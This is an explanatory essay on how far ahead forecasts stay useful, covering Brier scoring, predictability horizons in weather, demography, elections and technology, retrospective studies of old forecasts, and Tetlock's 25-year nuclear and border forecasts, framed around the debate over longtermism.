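# How far ahead can we predict, and can the distant effects of our actions be known?

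## What a predictability horizon is and why it matters for the far future

Forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they reach. Many quantities have a predictability horizon, the point at which the best available forecast is no more accurate than a crude rule of thumb, such as assuming that nothing will change. Meteorologists deal with horizons of a few weeks. Some philosophers and philanthropists worry about far longer ones, because people now fund work intended to benefit the distant future, and sceptics reply that nobody can tell whether such work will help or harm.

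The view behind the funding is longtermism. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and contrast it with familiar calls to plan a few decades ahead. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney states a stronger version, that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. Most of the dispute concerns this stronger version.

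The case for it rests on the size of the future. Tarsney notes that even if humans never leave Earth, civilization could last some 500 million years before the Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. He imagines a philanthropist with $1 million to give. Spending it on public health in poor countries might buy 10,000 years of healthy life. If the philanthropist instead funded research into pandemics that could end civilization, the money might make a slight difference to everything that comes afterwards, which would add up to a lot over 500 million years.

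Sceptics mostly accept the size of the far future but doubt that we can know how our actions will affect it. Tarsney quotes G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that our causal knowledge is "utterly insufficient" to tell us how the effects of two actions will differ, except over a fairly short time. Schwitzgebel goes much further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that we cannot justifiably think that even nuclear war or human extinction would be more likely to have bad consequences than good ones over a billion years.

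Schwitzgebel denies that we can know the sign of an action, meaning whether its total effect over all time is good (positive) or bad (negative). A donor can accept not knowing how large a benefit will be, but if she doesn't know the sign, she has no reason to think her money does more good than harm.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season tend to be accurate, but someone who knew nothing about today's weather, only that the Sahara is usually clear, would do just as well. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives this as an example of a forecast with high quality and little value.

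That sort of simple rule is a baseline. Common baselines are "no change" and "whatever the past frequency was"; a random guess is another, though it is usually easy to beat. Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than the baseline. This comparison matters because, as Luke Muehlhauser points out in his 2019 review of long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, people who forecast sport or the weather may get better scores than people who forecast new social movements simply because they picked an easier subject.

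For forecasts in the form of probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in weather forecasting in 1950. Count the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, take the gap between that and the stated probability *p*, square it, and average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who gives rain a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because confident mistakes add so much to the score, someone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%.

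Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. If you think rain is 70% likely and say so, you can expect to score 0.21 on average. If you exaggerate and say 100%, you can expect 0.30, which is worse. Without squaring, the honest forecast would average 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so everyone would do best by pretending to be certain.

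A good score takes two abilities that can come apart. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 30%, about 30% happen. Resolution means telling likely cases from unlikely ones, so that the events she calls likely really do happen more often than the others. The Brier score splits exactly along these lines:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

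The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the event happens, and is largest when it happens half the time. In Kolassa's worked example, a forecaster makes 64 forecasts and 30 of the events occur. Her calibration error is 0.012, her resolution 0.061 and the uncertainty 0.249, for a Brier score of 0.199. Someone who gives the overall frequency, 47%, every time has perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.249. The forecaster's skill is the reduction in error relative to him, which is about a fifth. All of it comes from her resolution, since her calibration is worse than his.

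Forecasts about the distant future can be easy to calibrate. As a forecaster looks further ahead and knows less, she should move her probabilities towards the event's usual frequency, until they match it at the predictability horizon. Her forecasts needn't be wrong at that point, but they add no information to that baseline.

### Each quantity has its own horizon

Weather forecasters have measured predictability horizons more carefully than anyone. In *Living with the butterfly effect*, Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015) define the horizon as the lead time at which a forecast stops being better than the climatological record, meaning the range of conditions expected from past years. For near-instantaneous air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, they put the horizon at 23 days over the northern hemisphere and 16.5 days over the southern. For eight-day averages, the southern figure rises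 to 25 days and the northern one exceeds 28, the longest lead time they could check. Monthly sea temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific are predictable up to a year ahead. Because the horizon depends on what is being forecast, where, and over what period it is averaged, there is no single limit to how far ahead we can predict the weather, let alone the future in general.

NASA's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* contains maps of all 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE. Astronomers are less sure where the later shadows will fall, because the Earth's rotation varies in ways they cannot fully predict. EclipseWise, an eclipse reference site, gives a standard error of 2.6 degrees of longitude for 2500 and 7.9 degrees for 3000. At the equator, 7.9 degrees is nearly 900 kilometres, so astronomers may know the day of an eclipse but not which country its shadow will cross.

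By the year 5000 the error is about 51 degrees. That is still better than picking a longitude at random, so strictly speaking the horizon for longitude is even further off, but the prediction is too inaccurate to plan a trip around. For this reason, *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines a forecast horizon by a threshold of usefulness, which can be stricter than beating a baseline. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that weather forecasts close to the horizon also have some skill left, but too little for most people to use.

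Birth rates are moderately predictable. In *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* (2024), the Global Burden of Disease collaboration tested its model on the years 2007 to 2021 against a baseline that froze birth rates at their 2007 level. The model beat the baseline for every age group of mothers. Its forecasts run to 2100, so most of them can't be checked yet. Frozen rates are a hard baseline to beat. In *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018) compared methods for predicting how many children women still of childbearing age would end up having. Across 1,096 birth cohorts in 29 countries, only four methods consistently did better than freezing current rates.

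Elections have a much shorter horizon. *The Timeline of Elections* (2015), a summary for the American Journal of Political Science, reports a comparison of over 26,000 polls from 45 countries with the eventual results. Two hundred days before the vote, predictions from polls typically missed by about 4 percentage points in parliamentary elections and 6 in presidential ones, and the gap between the two had almost disappeared by election day. How early we can forecast depends on how much error we accept. Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien, in *Election Forecasting*, found that polls six days before the vote were about as close to the result as polls on the eve of it. Allowing one extra point of error increases the lead time to 93 days.

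Further back than that, predictions quickly become unreliable, at least in American presidential races. RealClearPolling's *Do Early Polls Accurately Predict Election Results?* quotes Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien's finding that polls from the start of the election year have "virtually no predictive power". Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy lists which party will hold the majority two elections from now among the things that probably nobody can predict better than chance.

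### Forecasting the world and forecasting a difference

Forecasts of eclipses, births and votes are state forecasts, which describe what the world will be like at some date. A donor needs an impact forecast, which estimates the difference an action makes: what would happen if we took it, minus what would happen if we did not. David Rhys Bernard, then a doctoral researcher, explained this distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects. He says almost all earlier research on forecasting dealt with state forecasts. Impact forecasts are much harder to check, because we only ever see one of the two outcomes. Bernard's solution was to use randomised trials, in which researchers compare people who received some help with similar people who did not.

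A state forecast can be reliable when an impact forecast is not, and the reverse is also possible. A raffle with 1,000 tickets and one prize shows both cases. A forecast that ticket 412 will lose is right 999 times in 1,000. If someone gives the drum an extra turn before the draw, this will very likely change which ticket wins, but nobody can say whether it helps or hurts the holder of ticket 412. Suppose instead that she had bought another hundred of the 1,000 tickets. Nobody could reliably forecast the winner, but everyone would know that the purchase had improved her chances.

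Real systems can behave like the drum. Petchey and colleagues describe how the ecologist Peter Yodzis used models of food webs to study what a lasting change to one species, such as adding fish to a lake, would do to the others. Because it was uncertain how strongly the species affect one another, he counted the direction of an effect as settled if it was the same in at least 95% of cases. The direction was often not settled by this standard. Later researchers found effects whose direction is settled, but fewer of them in more complex food webs.

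Anyone can predict some effects of their actions very far into the future. Tarsney gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. He can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years and that it would not have been there without him, but this effect doesn't matter to anyone.

### The sceptical argument, step by step

Tarsney distinguishes doubt about whether we know how to improve the far future from doubt about whether anything we could do now would substantially improve it. He finds it hard to believe that nothing would. Someone who knew the objective chances of every outcome of every possible action could write a book of instructions for the world's key people and institutions, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Tarsney concludes that if we cannot improve the far future, it is because we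 don't know how.

The sceptic's argument about knowledge runs like this:

1. The accuracy of forecasts falls as they reach further ahead.
2. Past some horizon, nobody knows anything useful.
3. The value of work for the far future depends on its effects past that horizon.
4. So nobody knows the sign of that work.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from studies that check old forecasts against events and studies that score experts' probabilities at different distances into the future. Tarsney cites both kinds. Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts of the state of the world, so it leaves open whether forecasts of an action's impact also become less accurate in the same way as they look further ahead.

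Premise 2 needs more than evidence that accuracy declines over time. The best-known data on expert political forecasts come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and people often cite them as showing that accuracy declines toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser stresses the word "toward" in the Open Philanthropy review, and it matters because accuracy can decline for a long time without reaching chance. Evidence for an actual limit would have to come from elsewhere, and the usual candidate is chaos, the tendency of tiny initial differences to grow into large ones. For impacts, the most direct evidence is whether people can predict the results of long trials.

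Historical studies bear on premise 3 because they can show whether the effects of past choices lasted for centuries or faded. If effects always fade within a few decades, we barely affect the far future, and most of the value of any work lies close to the present. If some effects last, it matters a great deal whether anyone could have identified them beforehand. Tarsney finds it hard to name people who successfully predicted the future even a few centuries ahead, let alone the effects of their own actions on it, though he allows that the founders of family fortunes may be an exception.

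No data set settles whether the conclusion follows. That depends on philosophical arguments about cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds to judge which of two actions has the better total consequences, and about whether unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel in expectation, as the effects of an extra turn of the lottery drum do for the holder of ticket 412. The sceptic whom Tarsney sets out to answer draws a milder conclusion. This sceptic argues that longtermists' predictable influence on the far future is too slight to outweigh the good they could do now, not that they do harm. Testing this claim requires a calculation that weighs the rate at which influence fades against the size of the future.

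## Old forecasts of technology, population, energy and climate checked against events

One way to find out how far ahead people can forecast is to check old forecasts against what happened. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, that had scored large collections of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead. He found a few and commissioned another, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

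### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Much of the difficulty in checking old forecasts comes from vague wording. In 1980 forecasters expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Because they gave a figure and a date, we can compare their forecast with the actual population of about 6.2 billion and see that it was roughly 3% too high. In 1964 another group expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988. They didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable, or how many days ahead it had to reach, so nobody can judge whether they were right.

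Even a precise forecast is hard to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Long-range forecasters also rarely state probabilities. They use words like "possibly" and "likely", which can stand for very different odds, so we can't calculate a Brier score. Usually there is no baseline either, and without one we can't tell a skilled forecaster from one who stuck to easy questions.

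Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be careful. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises went back to check the results. When one set of forecasts did better than another, researchers can seldom say why, because the forecasters chose their own methods and subjects instead of being assigned them at random. It's also unclear how much this applies to a grantmaker today, whose staff write forecasts quickly while assessing a grant, sometimes about unprecedented events.

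### Four studies of technology forecasts

Of these four subjects, technology has the largest record of checked forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, re-examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied a much wider range of forecasters. Their sample contained 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

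Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then carried out the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). He applied much the same method to 16 reports from bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome, and included economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected forecasts about land warfare in 2020 that five writers, one of them a novelist, made in the 1990s.

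| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges rated it, on average, as a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
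| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | A tested system existed by 2020, with partial credit for near misses | 76% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects | Same 30% rule | 34% at 10 years, 33% at 11–20, 36% beyond 20 |

Success rates for long-range forecasts therefore run from 14% to 76%. Differences in scoring rules explain much of this range. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, and fails as too pessimistic if it happens in 1994. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success however early it arrived. They also dropped statements that were too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into a plain prediction. Their 76% measures how often the forecasters named something that armies could build by 2020, which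 is easier to get right than the date.

The scoring rule can't explain the gap between Fye and Mullins, because both used the 30% rule. In Mullins, where every technology forecast looked at least ten years ahead, 37% succeeded, compared with 14% of such forecasts in Fye. Mullins used a different set of documents, and this more than doubled the success rate. Muehlhauser picked these documents himself, favouring authors who seemed to have put real effort into their forecasts and to know how hard the job was. Perhaps such people forecast better or chose easier questions.

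The two studies also differ on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that it did, and New Space Economy reports that the pattern held when the team enlarged the sample to 1,055 forecasts in 2012. Mullins found no difference between forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20. But the 30% rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast counts as correct within a span of seven calendar years, and a thirty-year forecast within a span of nineteen. A flat success rate under this rule therefore means that forecasts became less precise in years, roughly in proportion to their length. The decline that Fye and colleagues found is more striking because it occurred even though longer forecasts were allowed larger errors.

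### Worse than a random guess?

Fye and colleagues went further and concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. That comparison requires a null model, a description of how someone with no knowledge would perform. Mullins describes the one used in the follow-up study. A guesser picks a date at random between 1 and 36 years ahead, and the event is assumed to be equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years (the longest forecast in the sample, 36 years, plus the largest error, 23). The guesser will then land within the 30% window about 21% of the time.

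Muehlhauser finds neither study's null model convincing. In his notes on the follow-up, he objects that the model treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, though many were not. For example, forecasters said in 1975 that the ground stations for deep-space communication in California, Spain and Australia would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. Another forecaster correctly said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. There is no date on which fusion first became insignificant, so comparing this forecast with a random date is meaningless.

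The 21% is also too high a benchmark for predictions of inventions that might never arrive. The null model assumes that every event happens at some point in the 59 years, but by Mullins's own count only 236 of the 423 events in the statistical analysis had happened. A guesser could succeed only on those 56%, which lowers the expected rate to about 12%, compared with the forecasters' 36%. A "worse than random" result under this model may therefore mean only that many of the predicted technologies never appeared, which is a real failure of forecasting but a different one from being worse than chance at dates.

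Mullins concluded, contrary to Fye, that all the forecasting methods beat an uninformed guess, which is also too strong. Her test looked for evidence that a method was worse than the guesser, and she counted the method as better if she found none. Four of the methods, including models and both kinds of trend analysis, had success rates well above the guesser's 21%. Forecasts from expert panels succeeded 17% of the time, and the test couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the shortfall.

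Kott and Perconti describe a small study with a more natural baseline. In 1981 researchers put together 18 scenarios for mental health care, nine they expected to happen within 30 years and nine they did not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions turned out right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty. This is modest evidence of skill at forecasting 30 years ahead, based on 18 questions about one subject.

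### Which technologies, and how sure the forecasters were

The studies disagree about overall accuracy, but they agree that forecasts about computing and communications did better than the rest. Albright judged about 80% of them correct, against less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computers and robots.

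Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967, and both trends continued, so forecasters only had to extend them. The forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list that the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Among the lowest-rated were human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining, neither of which followed an existing trend.

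Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, since elsewhere they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But he points out that they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds equivalent to somewhere between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the items on the first list were more likely than that.

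If Kahn and Wiener did give each item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The list still had some value, because a reader in 1967 who trusted the items on computers and ignored the rest would have done well. But Kahn and Wiener lacked a sense of which of their ideas were doubtful.

The evidence on which forecasting methods work best is weaker than it looks. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. The follow-up study found the opposite about whether events happen: only a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, against two thirds of those predicted by extending numerical trends. But nearly all of the expert forecasts in that study came from a single document, a 1964 report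 by the American research institute RAND, so we can't tell whether the result reflects expert forecasting in general or those particular experts, that year and those subjects.

### Famous hits and famous flops

Most arguments about long-range forecasting don't use samples of forecasts. Muehlhauser complains that each side instead lists a few old forecasts that support its view, either ones that now look prescient or ones that look embarrassing. Examples of both kinds are easy to find. If 1,000 people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right, and fifty years later we remember that person.

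In 2014, journalists celebrated the accuracy of predictions that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had made in 1964. The research group Arb checked the recorded predictions of Asimov and two other writers, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of them about events at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, reports in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) that Asimov got about half of his right, Clarke about the same, and Heinlein nearer 35%. He considers this a decent record, given that many of the predictions were far from obvious and none of the three writers was trying especially hard.

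The programmer and blogger Dan Luu disagrees. Three authors who are still famous are not a fair sample, so Luu took his futurists from an existing list to avoid choosing them by reputation. He concluded that their record was poor overall, and that this counts against longtermists' current attempts to predict the distant future. The few who did relatively well knew the field they wrote about deeply.

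Some of this disagreement depends on who scores the predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has rated 78% of his own predictions as entirely correct. Arb gave two points for clearly right, one for ambiguous and none for clearly wrong. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model apply the same scale to one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model and Arb's readers had ten predictions in common and scored seven of them the same, though the model generally gave lower scores. A different judge could easily have put a success rate of "about half" noticeably higher or lower.

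Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they counted only the technologies their writers had named, which leaves out any that nobody predicted. They think this may be the most serious limitation of their study, because a country that fails to foresee a new weapon is in as much trouble as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. Anyone trying to protect the distant future has the same problem, since a researcher in 1990 might have had a 76% success rate on her list of coming dangers and still have missed the most serious one.

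### Projections of population

Demographers, energy analysts and climate scientists publish forecasts as numbers for particular years, which avoids the worst problems of vague wording. We can measure how far off each forecast was and compare its error with that of a simple baseline.

Forecasts of world population have the best record. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) checked past projections by the United Nations and the World Bank, and found that the longest of them, made 40 years ahead, missed the world total by 4%. Our World in Data compared the UN's old projections with more recent estimates and also found that most were close.

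Comparing a 4% error with the errors of simple baselines helps show how much skill it reflects. The world's population roughly doubled between 1960 and 2000, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by half. Constant growth is a better baseline. By today's estimates, the population grew about 21% in the 1950s, and repeating that for four more decades gives 6.45 billion people in 2000, which is between 4 and 5% too high. On this one number, the professionals did about as well as the constant-growth rule. The rule had some luck, since growth sped up after 1960 and then slowed down. Extended to 2020, it gives a figure 20% too high because it can't account for the fall in birth rates in most of the world, as a demographer's model can.

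Smaller populations are harder to project. Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, describes past projections as quite accurate for the world as a whole and less so for individual countries. Within countries, errors can be large after only a few years. According to Data For India's *Population projections and their track record*, official projections made in 2006 underestimated the 2011 population of Tamil Nadu by 6.5% and that of Bihar by 6.1%. The error for one state after five years was therefore larger than the error for the whole world after forty. Age groups are also harder to project than totals, and the UN's projections have tended to be least accurate for small children and the elderly.

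Researchers can test a model without waiting decades by having it forecast years already past, as the Global Burden of Disease collaboration did with its birth-rate forecasts. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) tests 15-year birth-rate forecasts this way from three starting dates, using the same 144 populations for every model so that none benefits from an easier set. This method deals with several of Muehlhauser's complaints. One weakness is that people who build models today already know roughly how the last few decades went.

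*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2021) extended this kind of test to 50 years. It checked whether ranges that should contain the true value 68% of the time did so. For growth in income per person, inflation and labour productivity, several models came close to 68% in the typical country. By contrast, the economic forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded only 18% of the time, the lowest rate of any subject. The higher rate doesn't necessarily show better foresight, because a range can contain the true value 68% of the time simply by being wide enough.

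### Energy and climate

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 of how much energy Americans would use in 2000, and found that most were too high. Energy use had grown along with the economy for years, and the forecasters reasonably assumed that this would continue. They did not foresee how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. They also gave ranges that were too narrow, which is perhaps the worse mistake, since no one could fairly expect them to predict an embargo. New Space Economy concludes that long-range forecasters need to model society as well as technology.

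Climate scientists face the same difficulty, because how much the planet warms depends on how much people emit. But they can separate the question of how much people will emit from the question of how the climate will respond. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations.

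The researchers then corrected for emissions, because each projection combined a guess about future greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate with a model of how temperature responds to them. They compared the warming each model predicted for a given amount of extra heating from those influences with what happened in the real world. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection, for instance, used a fairly accurate model of the climate but ran too warm, largely because he expected more methane and more CFCs (refrigerant gases that governments agreed to phase out) than the atmosphere ended up containing.

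The correction is fair when the forecast is used to decide whether to cut emissions, because that decision depends on how much difference the gases make, which the corrected comparison tests. It isn't fair for someone who had to decide in 1988 how high to build a sea wall, since she needed to know the actual temperature and Hansen's figure was too high. The corrected comparison is the closest thing in the record to a check on an impact forecast decades ahead. It covers only the effect on temperature, though, and a policy's effect on human lives involves much more.

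### What the predictable quantities have in common

Kahn and Wiener thought that trends based on "large, aggregative phenomena" were easier to plan for than unique events. The record mostly supports them.

One reason some forecasts held up is inertia. Most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive now, so a demographer can badly misjudge births and still get most of the total right. Carbon dioxide also builds up slowly and stays in the air for a long time. In 1972 forecasters expected a concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, up from about 327 in 1972, so their forecast was much closer than an assumption of no change would have been. Inertia eventually stops helping. In 80 years nearly everyone alive today will be dead, and the size of the population will depend on the choices of people not yet born.

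Forecasts based on physical constraints stay useful for longer. Extra greenhouse gas traps heat whatever governments or voters do, so climate scientists can estimate average temperatures decades ahead, though not the weather on a given day. Energy analysts had no comparable law for predicting how much electricity a household would want in 2000.

Adding forecasts together also removes some of the error. Suppose a demographer's projections for 100 countries of equal size are each off by about 10%, some too high and some too low, with no connection between the errors. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is off by only about 1% (10% divided by the square root of 100). Migration is an extreme case, because someone who unexpectedly moves from India to Canada makes two national projections less accurate but leaves the world total unchanged. Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If birth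 rates everywhere fall faster than expected and every projection is 3% too high, the world total will also be 3% too high. This happened to the energy analysts. They were forecasting the total of millions of separate decisions, but the price of oil changed nearly all of them in the same direction.

Muehlhauser notes that some of Open Philanthropy's grants depend on stable long-run trends continuing, and the record gives some grounds for confidence in such trends, at least over a few decades. Other grants depend on events that have never happened, such as the arrival of a new technology, so forecasters have no trend to extend and no past frequency to start from. The old record of such forecasts consists mainly of lists like Kahn and Wiener's. Fewer than half of the developments that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely happened.

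## Expert and crowd forecasts scored over one to twenty-five years

Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for most of their predictions and made no plans to check them. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that avoided both problems. He asked experts on politics and economics to put a probability on each of a fixed set of outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same over the next five years. Someone guessing at random among three outcomes is right a third of the time, so Tetlock knew how well a person with no knowledge would do.

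He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and to beat past frequencies when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and the state of the economy. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. People often cite the book as showing that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts and that forecasting politics more than about five years ahead is futile, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that it showed neither.

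Tetlock's wording may have encouraged the second claim. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the scores for Open Philanthropy and found a smaller drop than the claim had led him to expect. Forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead were closer to chance than those looking one or two years ahead, but had not reached it. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when the scores were compiled, so there was almost no data on accuracy beyond five years.

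Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, ran forecasting tournaments for IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence. Most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, but Muehlhauser relays some longer-range results from an unpublished report to IARPA. The measure is roughly the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5. Superforecasters, the people with the best tournament records, scored well above 0.5 and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

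A predictability horizon depends on who is forecasting as well as on what they forecast. Ordinary forecasters seem to have reached their horizon after about a year, when the best forecasters were still making useful predictions. Muehlhauser thinks the superforecasters' results are compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy further ahead, though the project didn't run long enough to test this.

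### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead, and in 2022 he could score their answers. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would move. Four of the 1988 group specialised in nuclear weapons. In the 1997 group, 11 had written about nuclear weapons and 9 about secession, civil war or border disputes.

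Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were neither hopeless, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, nor trivial, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. So the nuclear list contained only plausible candidates, such as countries with a weapons programme or the means to start one. Within 25 years, the predicted change had happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases and 9 of the 40 border cases.

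One baseline was to predict "no change" every time. A second, harder to beat, was to give every case a probability equal to the rate at which such changes later occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The table shows Brier scores for the second baseline and for the forecasters (lower is better).

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Baseline | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
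| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| | All | 8% | 0.07 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | All | 15% | 0.13 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear experts did better than the other forecasters. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did acquire nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest, while the others gave 52% and 13%. When an expert put the chance above 50%, the event did not happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

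Expertise made no detectable difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. Experts also only matched superforecasters on 38 near-term questions from a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Forecasters' errors also grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. A rising Brier score doesn't prove that forecasters are losing skill, because more borders move in 25 years than in five, which gives everyone more to get wrong. The baseline's error also rose, by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. On borders the forecasters' error rose slightly more than that, going from roughly a third below the baseline's to an eighth below. The nuclear experts' error rose by only 0.03, and after 25 years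 it was still half the baseline's. If these figures are right, the horizon for borders may not be far beyond 25 years, while the experts were still far from the horizon for nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these curves, border forecasters looking a little over 50 years ahead do no better than someone who always says 50%, while nuclear experts still do comfortably better than that at 100 years. Relying on either projection would be unwise because each extends a curve from forecasts at only three time horizons. Always saying 50% is also a weak baseline for rare events. It scores 0.25, while someone who said in 1997 that no border would ever move would have scored a slightly better 0.23 over the next 25 years.

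### How much the 25-year study can prove

The study is very small. The five nuclear successes were only three separate events, because both lists included Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat every combination of country and time span as a separate case, but a forecaster who correctly predicted a North Korean bomb within ten years of 1997 was bound to be right about the 25-year span too. So the evidence for the experts' advantage is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

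The forecasters also worked fast, at about one country a minute, and had to choose from a scale that went up in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly changes the Brier scores, because the square of 0.03 is only 0.0009. But it means the data can't distinguish a risk of one in 30 from one in 3,000, which matters a great deal if the event is a catastrophe.

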